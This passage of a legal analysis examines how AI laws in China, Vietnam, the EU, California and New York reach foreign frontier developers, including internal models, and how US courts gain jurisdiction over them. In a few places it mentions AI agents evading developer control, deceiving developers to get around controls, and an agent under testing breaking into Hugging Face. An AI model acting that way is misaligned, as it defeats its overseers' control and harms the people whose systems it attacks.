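The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI in July 2023. Article 2, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, covers the use of generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It applies regardless of where the model was trained or the provider's nationality.

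The same article exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering services to the mainland public. The Singapore company would therefore have no duties under the measures if it trained a model on rented servers in Guangdong and sold it only in France. A Shanghai bank that used the model for its own staff's work would also be exempt.

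The measures do not define "the public", which makes supply to businesses harder to classify. Article 22's definition of a provider includes companies that offer generative AI services through a programmable interface (Library of Congress, 2023). If the Singapore company sold API access to any developer in China who signed up, the CAC could reasonably treat that as a service to the public. If it supplied only the Shanghai bank, the exemption would fit better, at least until the bank put the model into an app for its customers.

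A company that offers a service to the public also has duties covering how its model was trained. Article 7 requires providers to use data and underlying models from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property rights, with no exception for training abroad. It does not specify which country's law decides whether a source is lawful, so a company that trained its model in Singapore under Singapore's copyright exception could face the same argument in China as it does in the EU.

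The April 2023 draft would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before launch. Under Article 17 of the final version, only providers of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" need an assessment, and they must also file details of their algorithms. A chatbot open to the public probably qualifies, because it can discuss politics with a large audience. Providers deal with the CAC's provincial offices, so a company with no mainland entity has no obvious office to approach.

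If a service supplied from abroad breaks Chinese law or the measures, Article 20 allows the CAC to tell other organisations to take technical or other necessary steps against it. In practice, the CAC can have Chinese network operators block the service without needing a fine, a local representative or help from a foreign court. The article also confirms that the measures apply to foreign services, since a foreign service could not otherwise break them.

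Later Chinese rules have added duties without replacing this scope clause. Since September 2025, labelling measures have required visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content. These measures apply to services already covered by the earlier rules on algorithms and generative AI, so they cover few additional foreign companies.

An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law matters more for foreign developers that offer nothing in China. The law formerly held foreign organisations liable for attacks and similar acts against the country's critical information infrastructure. Since 1 January 2026, it has covered any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, and the police can freeze assets if the consequences are serious. A foreign developer with no Chinese users could therefore be liable if its AI agents broke into an ordinary Chinese company's network.

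Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* describes a draft on ethics reviews that would apply at an earlier stage, to AI research and development conducted in China that poses ethical risks, for example to health or public order. The Singapore company's training run in Guangdong could then need an ethics review, even though the 2023 measures exempt it.

### Vietnam's test of activity in the country

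Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The government portal's full translation, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026), is for reference only. Article 2 covers "foreign organizations and individuals participating in artificial intelligence activities in Viet Nam". Article 1 defines those activities as the research, development, provision, deployment and use of AI systems.

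These words leave unclear whether a company that runs its chatbot in Singapore takes part in an activity in Vietnam when Vietnamese people use it. Article 14(6) strongly suggests that it does. The article requires foreign providers of high-risk systems "provided in Viet Nam" to have a legal point of contact there, but it requires a commercial presence or an authorised representative only if the system needs certification before use. The legislature must therefore have expected the law to cover some providers with no Vietnamese office.

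Vietnam's law also covers a foreign company that trains a model in Da Nang, even if it releases the model only in France, because research and development count as AI activities. This has little practical effect, since most duties fall on providers, which supply a system or put it into use under their own name. A company that only develops a model must still avoid prohibited purposes, such as creating fake content that could seriously harm national security, and must handle and report serious incidents.

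If a Vietnamese firm puts its own brand on a chatbot built with the Singapore company's model, the Vietnamese firm is the provider. The Singapore company, as the model's developer, may still have to contribute to compensation, because when a high-risk system causes damage despite proper use, the deployer compensates the victim and can then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer.

Providers must assign each system a risk level before anyone uses it. High-risk systems can cause significant harm to people or to national interests. Medium-risk systems can confuse or manipulate users who do not realise they are dealing with AI or its output. For both levels, the provider must prepare a file explaining the classification and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology.

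Systems already in operation on 1 March 2026 have another 12 months to comply with the law, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. The law leaves many details, including the administrative penalties, to government decrees.

### The same chatbot in all three countries

Suppose the Singapore company launched a chatbot in October 2026 that writes text and makes images. It has 500,000 daily users in each of the three countries and no office in any of them. The company trained the chatbot's model with 5 × 10^25 operations and has annual revenue of 8 billion won, all from AI.

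| | South Korea | China | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the law applies | The service affects users in Korea | The service is open to the mainland public | The company provides an AI system in Vietnam |
| Before launch | Check whether the system is high-impact | Probably a security assessment and an algorithm filing | Classify the system and, if it is medium-risk, notify the ministry |
| Information for users | Advance notice and labels on output | Visible labels and hidden markers | Notice that they are dealing with AI, and machine-readable marks on images |
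| Local representative | Not required | No such rule, but filing is difficult without a local entity | Not required unless the system is high-risk |
| Likely response to a breach | Corrective order or a small fine, mostly deferred for now | Blocking | Suspension of the system or an administrative penalty |

China's requirements are the hardest to meet from abroad because the provider probably needs to complete official procedures before anyone uses the chatbot. Vietnam's notification requirement is easier to meet because the provider classifies its own system. South Korea requires no filing for this chatbot.

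If daily users doubled to 1 million in each country and stayed there for the last three months of the year, the company would need a Korean representative the following year. The increase would not change whether China's measures apply. In Vietnam, the number of users is one of the criteria for the risk level, so growth could help move the system into a higher category.

A company below the AI Basic Act's user threshold may still need a Korean representative under consumer law. From 21 January 2027, Korea's e-commerce act will require one from overseas businesses that averaged at least 1 million monthly users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year. A chatbot with 500,000 daily users could easily have 1 million monthly users. The Korea Times reports that the regulator, the Fair Trade Commission, met OpenAI and two other companies in October to discuss the rule. A three-month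 grace period will help companies adjust but will not postpone the deadline.

Of the three countries, only South Korea would add a duty for training a larger model, since its safety rules could apply once training compute reaches 10^26 operations. China's interim measures and Vietnam's law set no compute threshold, so under them a frontier developer has the same basic duties as a company with a small model.

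A customer's changes can also add to the foreign company's obligations. If a Vietnamese hospital adapted the chatbot for diagnosis and this created a higher risk, the hospital would have to work with the provider to reclassify the system. If the system were then classified as high-risk, the Singapore company would need a legal contact in Vietnam, even though it had launched only a general chatbot.

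### Large jurisdictions without such a clause

Several large jurisdictions have no comparable binding clause for frontier developers. The United Kingdom leaves AI mainly to existing regulators in each sector and had no frontier AI bill as of September 2026. Japan's 2025 AI act relies on government guidance and voluntary cooperation, with no penalties for developers. India's government concluded in November 2025 that it did not need a separate AI law at that stage. Canada's proposed AI and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Park also places Singapore among the countries that regulate AI sector by sector, so the company in the example has no general frontier AI statute to follow at home. A foreign chatbot provider in any of these markets may still have to comply with data protection and consumer law.

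## Models trained abroad and never offered on the domestic market

A developer's own staff usually get a new model before its customers do. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. He also cites a May 2026 report in which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, put companies' internal models about two months ahead of public ones on average. A developer may also never release a model. If it trains and runs that model abroad, nobody in the legislating state buys or downloads it, so a statute can cover the model only through some other connection to that state.

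Suppose the Singapore company trains a new model with 2 × 10^26 operations and keeps it for its own use. That figure is above every threshold in the EU and US state laws.

### Recital 97 and internal use in the EU

Recital 97 of the EU AI Act treats a model as placed on the market once its developer puts a system containing it into service. But it exempts models used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Models with systemic risk, however, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

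A tool that summarises the company's meetings meets both conditions for the exemption, but one that ranks applicants for jobs at an office in Lyon does not, because it affects the applicants' rights even though no customer sees it.

The European Commission's guidelines (2025) turned this exemption into a rule that internal use counts as placing on the market if it fails either condition. The rule was a late addition. The AI Office's April 2025 *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* quoted recital 97 in full on this point but left internal use out of its draft list of examples. The Commission says it will base its enforcement on the final guidelines.

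One can object that the recital only states when the duties do not apply, which does not mean they apply to all other internal use. In ordinary language, a company that uses its own tool has not supplied it to anyone. The Commission could reply that the exemption would be pointless if the duties could never apply to internal use.

The Commission's wording also leaves a territorial gap, because it mentions the Union when referring to people's rights but not when referring to products and services. Under a literal reading, a model essential to a service sold only in Japan would be on the Union market. That can't be right, and the guidelines themselves say the examples must fit the Act's definitions, which require supply on the Union market.

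### The debate on internal deployment

Pistillo's main argument for covering internal models relies on recital 97, because developers usually build such models into working AI systems. He adds that the Act already covers internal AI systems in general, so leaving out those that contain general-purpose models would exempt the most capable tools while regulating weaker ones.

The recital's sentence on systemic risk strengthens his case. It comes directly after the exemption for internal processes, so the natural reading is that the exemption does not protect the largest models. A developer could answer that the "relevant" obligations are only those that the Act's articles already impose.

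The argument against coverage starts from Article 2(1)(a), which covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models mentions only placing on the market. The legislature could have used the wider phrase for models but did not. If putting a system into service also brings in the model, that trigger comes from a recital and not from the article. Pistillo himself rejects a broad reading of another recital, on research, because recitals cannot depart from the Act's provisions.

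The better reading seems to be that the Act covers a systemic-risk model that people in the Union use, because this fits the Act's purpose and gives effect to every sentence of recital 97. The wording of Article 2(1)(a) still gives a developer a serious defence. If the Singapore company uses its model only in Singapore and nothing made with it reaches the Union, the Act does not cover it under either side's argument, because the model must be placed on the Union market and recital 97 cannot remove that condition.

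The result may differ if the company already sells an earlier version of the model in France. The European Commission expects providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including during their own later work on it. For these systemic-risk duties, the AI Office's narrower draft would have treated a developer's own modification as a distinct model if it significantly changed the risk, and presumed such a change above roughly 3 × 10^24 operations.

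The final guidelines dropped that limit. An unreleased version that the company has trained much further therefore still counts as the model it sells in France, and the company has to include it in its risk assessment. If the company instead starts a new pre-training run, the result is a new model that has never been on the Union market.

### The exclusions for research and development

Article 2(6) excludes a system or model only if scientific research and development is its "sole purpose". A general-purpose model will rarely qualify, because its developer normally trains it for many purposes. Recital 25 confirms that other systems remain covered even if researchers use them.

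The Act does not define scientific research, but recital 25 distinguishes it from product-oriented research. Pistillo looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes improving a production process. By analogy, he suggests that the research exclusion could cover a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the failure, but would not cover work on using chips more efficiently.

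The comparison is less helpful on scale. Pistillo points out that the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and still does pure science. The GDPR's broad concept of scientific research also includes privately funded work. Purpose is a better guide, although a discovery made for scientific reasons may later go into a product. If the Singapore company uses its model to design the successor it plans to sell, that use is clearly product-oriented.

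A general-purpose model inside a research-only system is a harder case. Because Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models, Pistillo thinks the system might be exempt even though the model is not. The developer would then be exempt from the duties for systems but not from the heavier duties for models with systemic risk.

Pistillo reads the separate exclusion in Article 2(8) for earlier research and testing as ending when internal deployment begins. In practice the two stages overlap. He quotes Anthropic's statement that it gave staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use and evaluation during late-stage training. A developer could call this testing, but that claim becomes less convincing as more staff rely on the model for ordinary work.

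### Internal use under the state laws

California's SB 53 explicitly requires a large frontier developer to cover catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, in both its safety framework and its regular summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. These risks can all arise without a release. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they include contributing to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people or to $1 billion in damage, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, and evading the control of the developer or user.

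The duties do not depend on location either. If the Singapore company's group has revenue above $500 million, the text requires it to send summaries to California even for a model that has never left Singapore. But if the company has no staff, servers or customers in California, the state's presumption against extraterritoriality should exempt it from both the summaries and the framework.

Little else in SB 53 would then apply, since the company has not deployed the model. The company would probably still have to report an incident that injured people in California, and the ban on false statements about risk could apply if it misled investors in Palo Alto. The law could reach considerably further if the company had a small safety team in San Francisco, because the state could then tie the internal-use duties to work done there.

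New York's RAISE Act does not cover a model that exists only abroad, because the model is not "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, even in part. The clause applies to each model separately, so selling a different model in New York does not change this. The words "in part" create some risk in edge cases. If an engineer spends a week in New York repairing the training code, then on a literal reading the company has developed the model partly in the state. A court might require a more substantial contribution, but the act sets no minimum.

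Illinois's strict presumption against extraterritorial application should keep SB 315's framework and audit duties from applying to a wholly foreign model. The South Korean and Chinese rules on AI services exclude purely internal use, and Vietnam's law covers only those who take part in AI activities in Vietnam.

### Four situations

Whether a law covers the company's unreleased model depends largely on how the model or its output reaches the state that passed the law. The table lists four situations and, for the last, two ways harm can arise.

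| Situation | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in Singapore use the model, and nothing made with it leaves | Not covered | Covered on the wording, but probably not once a court applies the presumption | Not covered |
| Staff in Singapore use it to build a different product, which the company sells in the jurisdiction | Probably covered if the model is essential to the product | Arguable | Internal model not covered |
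| Staff of the company's parent use it in the jurisdiction | Probably covered | Internal-use duties probably apply if the developer is large | Arguable |
| Thieves run stolen weights and cause harm there | Developer not covered | Incident report if people are killed or injured | Covered only on a wide reading |
| The company's agent causes harm there over the internet | Probably not covered | Incident report in some cases | Arguable |

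#### A different product sold at home

Suppose the Singapore company uses the large model to write training data for a small chatbot, which it sells in France, California and New York. In the Commission's view, coverage in France depends on whether the large model is essential for providing the chatbot. The guidelines do not define "essential". If the large model keeps producing data for monthly updates, it probably is essential. If the company switched it off before launch, it could argue that the model was essential for creating the chatbot but not for providing it. The wording allows this argument, although accepting it would exempt some of the most important internal uses.

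The AI Office may still learn about the large model. Under the EU code of practice, a signatory's report on a marketed systemic-risk model describes how the signatory plans to develop that model over the next six months, including any plans to use other AI models in that work. The European Commission also counts the computing used to generate private synthetic data towards the chatbot's total, which could put the chatbot over a threshold.

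A chatbot trained with 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, so selling it does not require a transparency report in California or New York. California could argue that the company is still a frontier developer because it trained the large model, and that selling Californians a product built with that model is a sufficient link to the state. New York could not make this argument, because its clause requires a link between the state and the frontier model itself. The rule on distilled models that New York dropped from the RAISE Act could have covered the chatbot.

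#### Use by a parent's staff

If the Singapore company had a parent in Munich whose engineers used the model over the network, the parent would be a deployer in the Union, even though the system comes from Singapore. This alone would mean little for frontier safety, since a deployer has few duties unless the use is high-risk.

Because the parent is a separate legal person, the Singapore company has supplied a system to a deployer for first use in the Union, which is the ordinary meaning of putting it into service. If the engineers worked for the company's own Munich branch, the system would be for "own use in the Union", which the definition also covers. In both cases, recital 97 would extend the model duties to the company, subject to the objection based on Article 2(1)(a).

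If the parent were in San Francisco, giving it the model would be a deployment under SB 53, and require a transparency report, if the parent counted as a "third party". The act does not settle whether it would, but affiliates' revenue counts toward a developer's size, which suggests that a corporate group is treated as one business. The better view is that the parent's use is internal. The duty to report on internal use would then have a real link to California, because people there are using the model.

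With a parent company in Manhattan, the dispute would be about the word "operating". The company could argue that its model operates only on the servers in Singapore. The state would have a stronger case that the model operates in New York if it is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on computers in Manhattan than if it only displays text in a chat window. If the engineers use the current model to write training code for the next one, the law could also cover the next model, because they would be developing it partly in New York.

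#### Stolen weights and agents

An unreleased model can cause damage in a country where its developer does no business. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that an agent can cause damage while it is still being tested. Its developer, OpenAI, is based in California and already sells its models widely, so the incident did not raise the question of foreign scope. That question would arise if the Singapore company's unreleased model did the same thing while running on servers in Singapore.

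The EU AI Act would probably not apply to the company, even if the victim were in Paris, because suffering an attack is not using the agent's output. The Act's rule on real-world testing only removes an exclusion, so the Commission would still need a link under Article 2(1), such as supply or use in the Union.

If an agent escaped control but only copied data, the escape would probably count as an incident in California only if the agent had deceived its developer to get around controls.

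Under New York's law, an agent differs from stolen weights because the company itself, rather than someone else, is operating the model. It is unclear whether an agent that acts on a computer in New York is operating there "in part". If it is, the law would apply only once the agent began acting there, which is too late for a safety framework to prevent the attack.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law would cover an attack on a Chinese network more directly. Other countries may be able to use their ordinary laws on computer crime or negligence.

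### Ways to close the gap

A legislature that wants to cover unreleased foreign models could write the link into the statute in one of four ways.

| Who or what the duty attaches to | Developers it would still miss | Legal risk | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons doing business in the state | Those with no business there | Moderate | Good while the developer values that business |
| Domestic affiliates of a developer | Those with no affiliate there | Moderate | Good for fines, weaker for information |
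| Training as such | None on paper | High | Poor without staff or assets in the state |
| Later entry to the market | Those that never enter | Lowest of the four | Good, but late |

An AI statute could cover any developer that does business in the state, a test California uses in SB 253, its 2023 climate disclosure law, for US companies with revenue above $1 billion. The statute would then cover the Singapore company's unreleased model if the company sold any product in the state. The company could object that selling a chatbot in Los Angeles has little to do with a research model in Singapore. It might also move its sales into a separate company, so the legislature would have to specify whether that company's business counts as the developer's.

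A duty on affiliates would deal with that manoeuvre by requiring the local sales company to obtain and file the developer's risk assessments. Officials could fine the local company if it failed to do so. But a subsidiary cannot order its parent to hand over safety documents, and foreign law may forbid the parent to do so. A court may also hesitate to punish one company for another's failure to disclose. The group could avoid the duty by selling through an independent distributor and having no affiliate in the state.

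SB 53's definitions are already based on training itself. The California Legislature could overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality by adding that the act applies wherever the training takes place. That would settle what the statute means but would invite a challenge to the state's power to pass it. Enforcing the act would be even harder, because California cannot count the computing operations used for training in a Singapore data centre, and a company with no presence or assets in the state can ignore its demands.

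The remaining option is to make disclosure a condition of later market entry. Before selling any model in the state, a developer would have to publish a risk assessment covering the frontier models it had used internally during the previous year. The law would regulate the sale, which takes place at home, and the state could block it if the developer refused to publish. The EU already does something similar when it expects providers to assess a marketed model's risks over its whole lifecycle. A foreign developer could still object, as critics do about the EU's copyright duty, that the condition regulates its conduct abroad.

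The main drawback of this approach is that reports can come late. If a report on GPT-4 had been due at release, it would have come after six months of internal use. A developer could also delay entering the domestic market, or never enter it, to avoid disclosure.

Even so, a market-entry condition combined with a duty on affiliates looks like the best option for a legislature. It would cover most large commercial developers while relying on sales and companies within the state. A training-based duty would mainly add developers that have neither, whom the state has the least power to compel. For them, a duty to report harm within the state has a firmer legal basis, though it would still depend on their cooperation.

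## When a state court has power over a foreign developer

A state law can cover a developer that no court in the state has the power to judge. To collect SB 53's civil penalties, California's attorney general has to sue, and a court without personal jurisdiction over the developer must dismiss the case if the developer objects. A Hangzhou laboratory with no American activity meets SB 53's definitions, but a California court would almost certainly lack personal jurisdiction over it. The laboratory could also ignore the lawsuit and contest jurisdiction later, when the state tried to collect the penalties.

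### The constitutional test

The Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause limits a state court's power over outsiders. The modern test comes from *International Shoe Co. v. Washington* (1945), in which Washington demanded unemployment contributions from a Missouri shoe company that had about a dozen salesmen in the state but no office. The US Supreme Court allowed the claim, holding that a state can bring an outside company to court if the company has "minimum contacts" with the state and the lawsuit is consistent with "fair play and substantial justice".

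General jurisdiction lets a court hear any claim against a company, wherever the events took place, but only if the company is "at home" in the state. That normally means the state where it is incorporated or has its main office. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a German carmaker was not at home in California despite its US subsidiary's large sales there. A developer incorporated and run in Singapore, Hangzhou or London is therefore not at home in any US state, however many Americans use its models.

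Specific jurisdiction covers only claims connected with what the company did in the state. The Ninth Circuit set out the usual test in *Briskin v. Shopify, Inc.* (2025), the leading decision on online services. The claimant must show that the company deliberately directed its activities at the state or its residents, and that the claim arises out of or relates to those activities. If the claimant shows both, the company can still defeat jurisdiction by making a compelling case that it would be unreasonable.

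A company can also consent to a court's power. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law under which out-of-state companies accept general jurisdiction when they register to do business there. On 5 October 2026, the Court declined to take up the dispute again, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Norfolk Southern v. Mallory* (2026). The foundation had filed a brief against Pennsylvania's claim.

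None of the three states with frontier AI laws generally treats registering to do business in the state as consent to its courts' jurisdiction. New York's highest court rejected that rule in 2021, and California courts have taken the same view. Illinois adopted a consent rule in 2025, but only for claims about toxic substances. A legislature could make filing an AI disclosure statement count as consent to lawsuits under the act, but that would bind only the developers that filed one.

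### Products that arrive through another company

The cases on foreign manufacturers matter for developers whose models reach a state inside another company's product. In *Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987), a Japanese company had sold tyre valves to a Taiwanese tyre maker, whose tyres reached California. After a motorcycle accident there, the tyre maker wanted the Japanese company to share the cost. The Supreme Court held that a California court could not reasonably hear this dispute between two Asian companies. The justices split evenly on whether knowing that a product will reach a state is a sufficient contact, or the manufacturer must also do something aimed at that state, such as advertising there.

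The Court still had no majority on that question in *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011). An English company's metal-shearing machine had injured a worker in New Jersey. The company sold its machines through an independent American distributor, and no more than four had reached New Jersey. Six justices found no jurisdiction. Four reasoned that the company had targeted the United States but not New Jersey, while the other two thought that earlier cases did not allow jurisdiction based on so few sales.

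These decisions weaken the wide reading of New York's RAISE Act, under which a Texas company's app can bring a London company's model within the act. If the London company itself has no dealings with New York, it could rely on *Nicastro* to have the attorney general's lawsuit dismissed. The state would have a better case if the London company helped the Texas company find New York customers or gave those customers technical support.

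State courts do not always give foreign suppliers this protection. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Samsung v. Peters* (2026), a Minnesota court claimed jurisdiction over Samsung for an injury caused by a third party's deliberate misuse of its product. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case in June 2026, which left the ruling in effect without endorsing it.

*Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) made it easier to prove the link between a claim and a company's contacts with the state. Two accidents, in Montana and Minnesota, involved Fords that the company had designed, built and first sold in other states. Ford argued that nothing it did in either state had caused the accidents. The Supreme Court held that a claim can "relate to" a company's contacts without being caused by them, and that it was enough that Ford advertised, sold and serviced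 the same models in both states.

Suits against foreign manufacturers can still fail after *Ford*. Reed Smith reports that federal courts in Arizona and Idaho dismissed product liability claims against a Chinese electric vehicle maker that the law firm represented. In the Arizona case, the plaintiff had shown neither that the company deliberately did business in the state nor that his claims related to its contacts there.

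### *Briskin* and the later online cases

Shopify, a Canadian company, processes payments for online shops. Brandon Briskin, a Californian, alleged that it secretly installed tracking software and collected his data when he bought something on his phone. Shopify argued that it treated California like every other state. In April 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, rejected that defence and overruled its earlier cases that had required a website to single out a state. An interactive platform now "expressly aims" its conduct at a state if its contacts there are its own choice and not "random, isolated, or fortuitous".

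The reach of the Ninth Circuit's ruling is unclear. *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (Goldman, 2025) describes two readings. On the narrow one, a company can be sued wherever it knowingly makes online sales, if the claim relates to the sale. On the broadest, any website that puts a file on a Californian's computer can be sued in California, even if it does not know where its users are. Goldman expects the rule to fall somewhere between the two. The court kept its older requirement of "something more" than a passive website that people in the state can open.

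In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied *Briskin* in *Freeman v. 3Commas Technologies OU*. 3Commas, an Estonian company, sold cryptocurrency trading software to Californians, who sued over a data breach. The court found jurisdiction by two votes to one. The company could see users' internet addresses, charged tax according to their location, had a privacy policy with a section on California rights, and had agreed to California law in a contract with a San Francisco supplier. The dissenting judge objected that the plaintiffs had not shown that the company knew they were in California. The decision is not binding precedent.

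*Briskin* has limits. The law firm Dechert found that some early decisions citing it found jurisdiction and others did not. Two weeks after the 3Commas ruling, the Ninth Circuit found no jurisdiction over a New York wine shop with a name similar to the plaintiff's (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of California Drink Shop's Trademark Claims*, 2026). California's state courts, where the attorney general would normally sue, do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, although they may find its reasoning persuasive.

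The closest comparison to a lawsuit under SB 53 is the Vermont attorney general's lawsuit against Meta over the design of Instagram. Meta argued that neither the company nor the app's design had specific ties to the state, as Fortune (2026) reports. The Vermont Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed in *State of Vermont v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The state had not alleged that Meta made any safety statement or omission in Vermont or aimed one at Vermonters. But the court reasoned that Meta could "fairly expect" potential users to rely on its public assurances, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Hits Setback as Vermont Court Says Addiction Case Can Go On* (2025).

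A state could use the same reasoning against a developer that sells its model locally but publishes no safety framework. The comparison isn't exact, because Vermont accused Meta of misleading people, while a developer without a framework may have said nothing.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's appeal in May 2026 without giving reasons. In its *Application for Extension of Time* (2025), Meta had pointed out that the Court has repeatedly left open how internet contacts count. A future ruling could therefore narrow both the Vermont decision and *Briskin*. Many state governments want the broader rule. Thirty states, including California, New York and Illinois, and the District of Columbia supported Briskin, according to Insurance Journal's *Shopify Must Face Data Privacy Lawsuit in US* (2025).

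### New York's long-arm statute

A state court also needs authority from its own legislature, usually in a long-arm statute, which defines when the state's courts may hear claims against out-of-state defendants. The California and Illinois statutes extend as far as the Constitution allows. New York's statute, section 302 of its Civil Practice Law and Rules, lists specific acts, and the claim must arise from one of them.

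The most useful category for the attorney general covers anyone who "transacts any business" in New York or contracts to supply goods or services there. Paid subscriptions fit it well. In a case about a cryptocurrency called AlibabaCoin, the sellers argued that their sales to New Yorkers were really ledger entries made in Minsk. The court held that a sale happens where the buyer clicks to accept the terms, according to Orrick's *The World in U.S. Courts* (2019). A free service fits less well because the user buys nothing.

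Another category covers a wrongful act outside New York that injures a person or property inside it, if the defendant earns enough from business in the state or across borders. If a London company publishes no safety framework, it may be hard to identify anyone in New York whom the omission injured. A California court would not face this difficulty because it could go straight to the constitutional test.

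The difference between the two states' rules is smaller than their wording suggests. In *Licci v. Lebanese Canadian Bank* (2012), New York's highest court held that a foreign bank transacted business in the state by repeatedly sending money through an account there. The court required a meaningful link between that business and the claim, but not a causal one. The decision would help New York in a case against a Singapore company that serves French customers from rented servers in New York, because the company repeatedly uses a New York facility by choice.

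### Four possible contacts

If a foreign developer is sued for failing to write a safety framework, the failure probably occurred at an office abroad. The state cannot base jurisdiction on its own interest in receiving the document, because the Supreme Court held in *Walden v. Fiore* (2014) that the necessary link must come from the defendant's own contacts with the state. The table applies this rule to a large frontier developer.

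| Contact in the state | Is it a sufficient contact? | Does the claim relate to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid API accounts | Strong case | Probably, for the models sold there |
| Free chatbot open to all | Fairly strong if the developer knows it has users there | Probably, for the chatbot's model |
| Open weights on another company's site | Weak case without more | Only if the downloads count as the developer's contact |
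| Research office | Very strong case | Depends on what the office does |

A foreign developer that sells API accounts to customers in the state takes their money and usually has their billing addresses, which would answer the dissent in the 3Commas case. One or two small accounts might still be too few under *Nicastro*. The state's claim relates to the sales because the framework explains how the developer controls the risks of the product it sells. The developer could reply that nobody in the state was harmed, unlike in *Ford* and *Briskin*. But the law requires a framework in order to prevent harm, so a court is unlikely to make the state wait for an accident. The link between the claim and the sales is weaker for a model that the developer keeps for its own staff abroad.

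**A free chatbot** exchanges messages with each user and often requires an account, so it is far from a passive website. The developer may also profit from free users through advertising or by training on their conversations. The difficult question is what the developer knows about where its users are. If it can see from IP addresses that thousands of them are in California, a court following *Briskin* would probably find jurisdiction. If it advertises only in Japan and rarely checks users' locations, the outcome is much less certain. Blocking Californian addresses would be the safest defence, although the dissent in *Briskin* worried that it would discourage online business.

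A Hangzhou laboratory that uploads open weights to an American repository may have no dealings with the Californians who download them. The nearest California precedent is *Pavlovich v. Superior Court* (2002), which concerned a man in Texas whose website carried code for defeating DVD copy protection. The California Supreme Court found no jurisdiction over him, even though he knew the code could harm California's film industry.

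A California court has a stronger case for power over the laboratory if the laboratory uses the weights to attract paying customers, or reviews download requests and approves Californians. The laboratory's contract with the repository could also support jurisdiction. The majority in the 3Commas case counted a supplier contract that chose California law in favor of jurisdiction, but the dissent noted that the users' claims had nothing to do with that contract. The same objection would apply to a claim about a missing framework.

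**A research office** with staff is a deliberate and lasting contact with the state, but it does not make the company at home there. If a San Francisco team builds or tests the model that the framework should cover, the claim clearly relates to the office's work. If the team studies robotics and has no part in the model, the developer has a good argument that the claim is unrelated to the office. Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company, Inc. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025) describes a similar argument by Perplexity, a San Francisco AI company that publishers sued in New York. The publishers pointed to its staff and marketing there, and Perplexity replied that their claims were not sufficiently connected to those contacts. The court refused to dismiss the case.

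A developer may also put the office in a separate subsidiary, whose contacts with the state do not automatically count as the parent's. Vinson & Elkins' *A Major U.S. Jurisdictional Victory Secured for Chinese Parent* (2026) describes a January 2026 ruling in which a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed all antitrust claims against Wanhua Chemical's parent company in China. An attorney general would therefore want evidence that the parent itself directs the American team's work.

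Developers with real business in the state will rarely defeat jurisdiction by arguing that it is unreasonable. In the 3Commas case, the court saw little threat to Estonia's sovereignty because the claims rested only on US state law. A Chinese laboratory could make a stronger sovereignty argument if Chinese law forbade it to publish the framework. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Reverses Personal Jurisdiction Decision in Lufthansa Case* quotes a judge who gave weight to a conflict with Saudi Arabia's sovereignty in a California privacy case, but disagrees with him.

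### Federal claims against foreign AI companies

Claims under federal law can be easier to bring against foreign companies. In 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued the Chinese and Singaporean companies behind MiniMax, whose Hailuo service generates images and videos, for allegedly copying the studios' characters. In May 2026 a federal court in California refused to dismiss the case. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that the court counted contacts with the United States as a whole and found that an application to register the MiniMax name as a US trademark was enough at this stage.

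The ruling is of little use to a state attorney general. The federal rule that lets courts add up nationwide contacts applies only to claims under federal law, and SB 53 is a state law. The ruling's reasoning is also questionable, because a trademark application has no obvious connection to copying Disney's characters.

The case also shows how long it can take to deliver court papers abroad. In December 2025 the judge threatened to dismiss the suit because the studios had filed no proof of delivery, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Tells Studios to Serve AI-Copyright Suit or Face Dismissal* (2025). The companies' American lawyers later agreed to accept the papers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Disney v. Minimax case marches on as Disney served Quinn Emanuel attorneys* (2026) notes that this would spare the studios formal delivery under the Hague Convention, a treaty on serving documents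 in other countries. A Hangzhou laboratory with no interest in the American market would have less reason to cooperate.

### *Fuld* and a possible federal AI statute

Congress could give federal courts wider power than a state can give its own courts. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (June 2025), American victims of attacks abroad relied on a 2019 law that treated the Palestinian organisations as consenting to jurisdiction by actions such as paying the families of people who had killed Americans. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, holding that the Fifth Amendment, which governs federal courts in such cases, does not impose the same limits that the Fourteenth Amendment imposes on the states.

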